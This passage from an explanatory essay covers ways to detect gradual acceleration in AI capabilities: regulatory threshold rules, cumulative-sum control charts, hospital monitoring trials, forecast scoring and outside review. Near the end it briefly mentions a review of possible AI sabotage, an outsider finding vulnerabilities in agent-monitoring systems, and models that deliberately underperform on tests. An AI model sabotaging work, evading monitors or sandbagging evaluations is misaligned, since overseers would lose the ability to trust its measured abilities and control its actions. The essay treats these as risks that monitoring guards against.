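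The law now sets part of the schedule. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show they meet their duties under its AI Act. Under the provisions METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not reached, so there is always another threshold ahead. They run light tests at set points, such as after a certain time or amount of training, and a full assessment before release. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds.

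California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Both sets of rules make companies assess risk at regular intervals, but leave them to propose how much capability is too much.

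There is little evidence on whether thresholds make AI companies act sooner. At least one threshold has led to a decision, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. But nobody has compared similar developers with and without thresholds, and companies more worried about risk may be more likely to adopt them.

### Adding up small surprises

A threshold shows when a model has reached a dangerous level, but a company may also want to know long before then that progress is running ahead of its plans. Factories handle this kind of problem with a *cumulative-sum chart*, which adds up small deviations that would each look like chance.

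To use it for AI, a company would write down a forecast of a capability index and then compare each new reading with it:

x = (observed index − forecast)/typical size of the forecast error

S_new = max(0, S + x − k)

S starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k at every reading stops ordinary noise from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the shift that the user most wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, that gives k = 0.5. Among charts with the same rate of false alarms, a chart with k set this way detects the chosen shift soonest on average.

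The "max" in the formula stops S from falling below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that otherwise a run of good results could hide a later decline. Without the limit, a slow year for AI would build up a large negative sum, which a later acceleration would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

In this invented series, the typical forecast error is 2 index points, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

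| Reading | Index minus forecast (points) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | +1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | +3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | +0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | +3.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | +2.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 9 | +3.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | +2.6 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

Each of the eight readings is less than two standard deviations above the forecast, so someone who considered them separately could dismiss them all. But eight readings in a row above the forecast are hard to attribute to chance.

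The usual alternative is a *three-sigma rule*, which raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the forecast. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this rule with a cumulative-sum chart for independent, normally distributed readings. The chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and keeps a second sum to detect falls.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average readings until a cumulative-sum alarm | Average readings until a three-sigma alarm |
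|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma rule and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for a very large shift, so some factories use both.

If AI progress sped up, the gap between the index and the forecast would keep growing, unlike the shifts in the table. Suppose a company takes a reading every month, expects 16.6 points a year and has the same typical error of 2 points. Ignoring random error, both methods would raise an alarm in the fifth month if the pace doubled. If the pace rose by only a quarter, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm in month 11 and the three-sigma rule in month 18. The cumulative sum chart is therefore most useful for small accelerations, which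 people are also most likely to dismiss.

All of this depends on the company not changing the forecast. If it refitted the forecast to the latest scores after every release, the forecast would move like the reference point in Helson's theory. The gap would stay small, and S might never reach the limit, however fast the models improved.

### Too few models, and too much alike

The table measures delays in numbers of readings. A factory can take a reading every few minutes, but the leader on Epoch's index has changed only about every seven weeks. At one reading per change, ten readings would take more than 16 months, and 44 would take almost six years. Retesting a model makes its score more precise but does not show how good the next model will be.

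The standard limit of h = 5 also suits factories better than AI. At one reading every seven weeks, 465 readings between false alarms is more than 60 years, and few organisations need false alarms to be that rare. Lowering h to 3 on a chart that detects only rises would cut the average delay to a little over six readings, or about ten months. By a standard approximation, false alarms would still occur only once in about 120 readings, or 16 years. Another option is to start S at half the limit instead of at zero. With h = 5, this cuts the delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4 if the shift has already happened when the chart begins, and barely increases false alarms.

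These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is unlikely for AI. Successive models share training methods, data and often a developer, so if one beats the forecast, the next probably will too. This makes a run of high readings weaker evidence of a lasting change. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further reading back, ten readings give roughly as much information about the average as three or four independent ones.

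Correlation of this kind produces false alarms. *Robust Online Detection in Serially Correlated Directed Network* (2021) tested several charts on a week of network data in which nothing had changed. Two conventional charts raised an alert, but two that corrected for correlation did not. A company could make a similar correction by predicting each forecast error from the previous one and charting only the remainder, although it would need enough past data to estimate the correlation.

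*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) shows that when readings do not follow a bell curve, false alarms can be much more or less frequent than planned. It proposes setting the limit by repeatedly resampling past data, but AI has a short history. A factory would typically use 100 or more readings to learn how much its process normally varies, whereas the lead on Epoch's index had changed only 17 times since early 2024. If a company underestimates the normal variation, its limits will be too tight and it will chase false alarms. A company should probably treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that progress has sped up.

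### Do alarms change what people do?

Hospitals have tested these charts on a large scale, though there seem to be no trials in AI companies. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to use control charts or carry on as usual. Every quarter, the departments using the charts put them up in the operating room to show deaths, repeat operations and other serious problems. In each of these departments, a surgeon and a colleague led meetings about the results, kept a log of changes and made a plan for improvement.

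The risk of a major problem within 30 days of surgery fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4). That is one fewer patient with such a problem for every 114 who had surgery. Departments that followed the programme most closely improved more, though they may have been better run to begin with. The trial tested the whole programme, so the meetings may have mattered more than the charts. The average department held seven meetings in two years and recorded about 20 changes to its care.

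A trial in 29 American hospitals suggests that better detection may not be enough. The trial, reported in *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022), added improved control charts to the hospitals' existing checks for infections after surgery. The existing checks led to 24 formal investigations and the improved charts to 74, which also uncovered many more lapses in good practice. Yet infections did not fall. The rate was 0.79 per 100 operations with the existing checks alone and 0.87 with the improved charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two trials differed in many ways, so they cannot show exactly why one programme worked. But it seems plausible that the French teams gained from having to agree on changes and record them, and a company that only adds an AI dashboard should not expect the same benefit.

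England has a national system with a clearer chain of responsibility. A team at Imperial College London runs cumulative-sum charts of hospital deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures. When a hospital's sum crosses a preset limit, the team writes to the hospital and the regulator, which usually asks the hospital what it has done to improve. An early alert helped start the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

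Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, studied 172 alerts and found that the risk of death was 61% lower nine months later. Most of the fall came too early for the alert letters to have caused it. Average monthly deaths in the affected groups dropped from 3.8 just before the alert to 2.5 in the three months after it, and hospitals typically received the letter only at the end of those three months. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves. Others probably just had an unusually bad run, which triggered the alert and then ended. If a company's AI forecasts improve after an alarm, the improvement may likewise reflect the end of a bad run rather than an effect of the alarm.

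### Keeping the first scan

Doctors who monitor slow-growing brain tumours face a problem very similar to that of people who follow AI releases. They see each patient's scans for years and usually don't have time to compare the latest one with all the others. Fathallah-Shaykh, DeAtkine and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without longitudinal volume measurements*, used software to measure tumours on old scans and flag the first lasting change from the baseline. Among 29 patients, doctors with these measurements would have found growth after a median of 14 months. The doctors who originally compared the scans by eye took a median of 44 months, by which time the typical tumour had grown by 174%. These medians exclude five patients for whom the two methods did equally well. The software also helped doctors find growth in 13 of 22 patients whose tumours had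 seemed stable.

The seven doctors knew the software's results when they checked them, which may have made them more likely to agree. The study also did not test whether earlier detection helped patients live longer. A follow-up with newer software, *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without artificial intelligence-measured longitudinal volume* (Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026), found growth a median of 21 months earlier than the original doctors had. Without a human check, however, the software reported growth in 4 of 16 patients who had none. A doctor's review usually took a few minutes or less.

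An AI company could keep a "first scan" by saving each model's answers to a fixed set of requests. Twice a year, reviewers would compare the newest answers with the oldest ones and with the previous model's, without knowing which were which. Some pairs would come from the same model. The Arena votes suggest that people can still reliably choose the better answer after their standards have risen. But no study has tested whether reviewing old outputs this way improves an organisation's decisions about AI. The tumour studies suggest that the company should measure the answers as well as look at them.

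### Forecasts and milestones on the wall

Written forecasts make it harder for people to convince themselves afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. A company could ask its staff every quarter for the probability that a model will pass a certain test within a year, and score the answers on a fixed date. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave 20% to an event that happened scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04.

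The direction of the errors is at least as useful for detecting a slow trend. If forecasts are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row will be too low only about 3% of the time. The company could agree in advance to reconsider its assumed growth rate after such a run. But several forecasts that depend on the same new model would provide little more evidence than one. Lifland and Kokotajlo's published grades for *AI 2027* show that people can score forecasts this way in public, but not that doing so makes an organisation act sooner.

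Managers who ignore a curve may respond better to a milestone, as people did to the record of whether a lake froze. A company could post a row of boxes for tasks that take a skilled person one hour, two hours, four hours and so on, and tick each one when a model reaches an 80% success rate. The ticks will come at regular intervals if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, and closer together if growth speeds up. With a single box, such as "can do a day's work", people could wrongly think that nothing happened until someone ticked it, so the company should use several and show the underlying measurements next to them. Liu and colleagues tested their charts on the public's views of climate change, so it is still a guess that milestones would influence decisions about AI.

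### Reviewers from outside

People who approved the last ten small changes may find it hard to object to the eleventh, but an outsider who starts from the original rule hasn't made those concessions. METR, an outside organisation, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, including one on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

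This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed, but weaker evidence that they can detect drift, because a company may overlook a vulnerability without having lowered its standards. To test for drift, a company could give reviewers the first version of a rule and the latest results, and ask for a judgment before showing them the revisions in between. Reviewers, like insiders, get used to what they see, so the company would need to replace them every few years. They also need some independence, which NASA's safety staff lacked when the projects they checked paid for their work.

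Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that every test had happened on time but would have no opportunity to say that the threshold was too high.

### What these practices cost

The more things an organisation watches, the more false alarms it gets. In England, each chart of hospital deaths had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. But there were about 135 hospital groups with 122 charts each, so Cecil and colleagues estimated that chance alone could produce about 17 alarms a year, or up to 19% of the total. A company that charted 100 AI capabilities with h = 3 would get an average of about five false alarms for every six updates of the charts. With h = 5 it would get about one for every nine updates, but would take longer to notice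 real changes. The English team kept its false-alarm rate low because staff who learn that most alarms are false will start to ignore them.

People may also game a measure once decisions depend on it. If a 50% score on a programming test triggers expensive safety work, a developer has a reason to stop at 49%, or to test the model without the tools that would help it most. Even an honest developer can underestimate a model by testing it badly. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The EU code requires signatories to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full abilities and to guard against models that deliberately perform badly. Gaming would be harder if outside testers chose some of the tasks and didn't announce them beforehand.

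Finally, a rule can become less strict in effect when AI progress speeds up, even if nobody changes it. When the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months, a company that tested every six months would have seen it grow about 1.8-fold between tests. Now that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, it would grow more than threefold between tests on the same schedule. Companies could avoid this by tying their tests to growth in capability as well as to the calendar, and by giving every rule a date on which someone has to justify keeping it.
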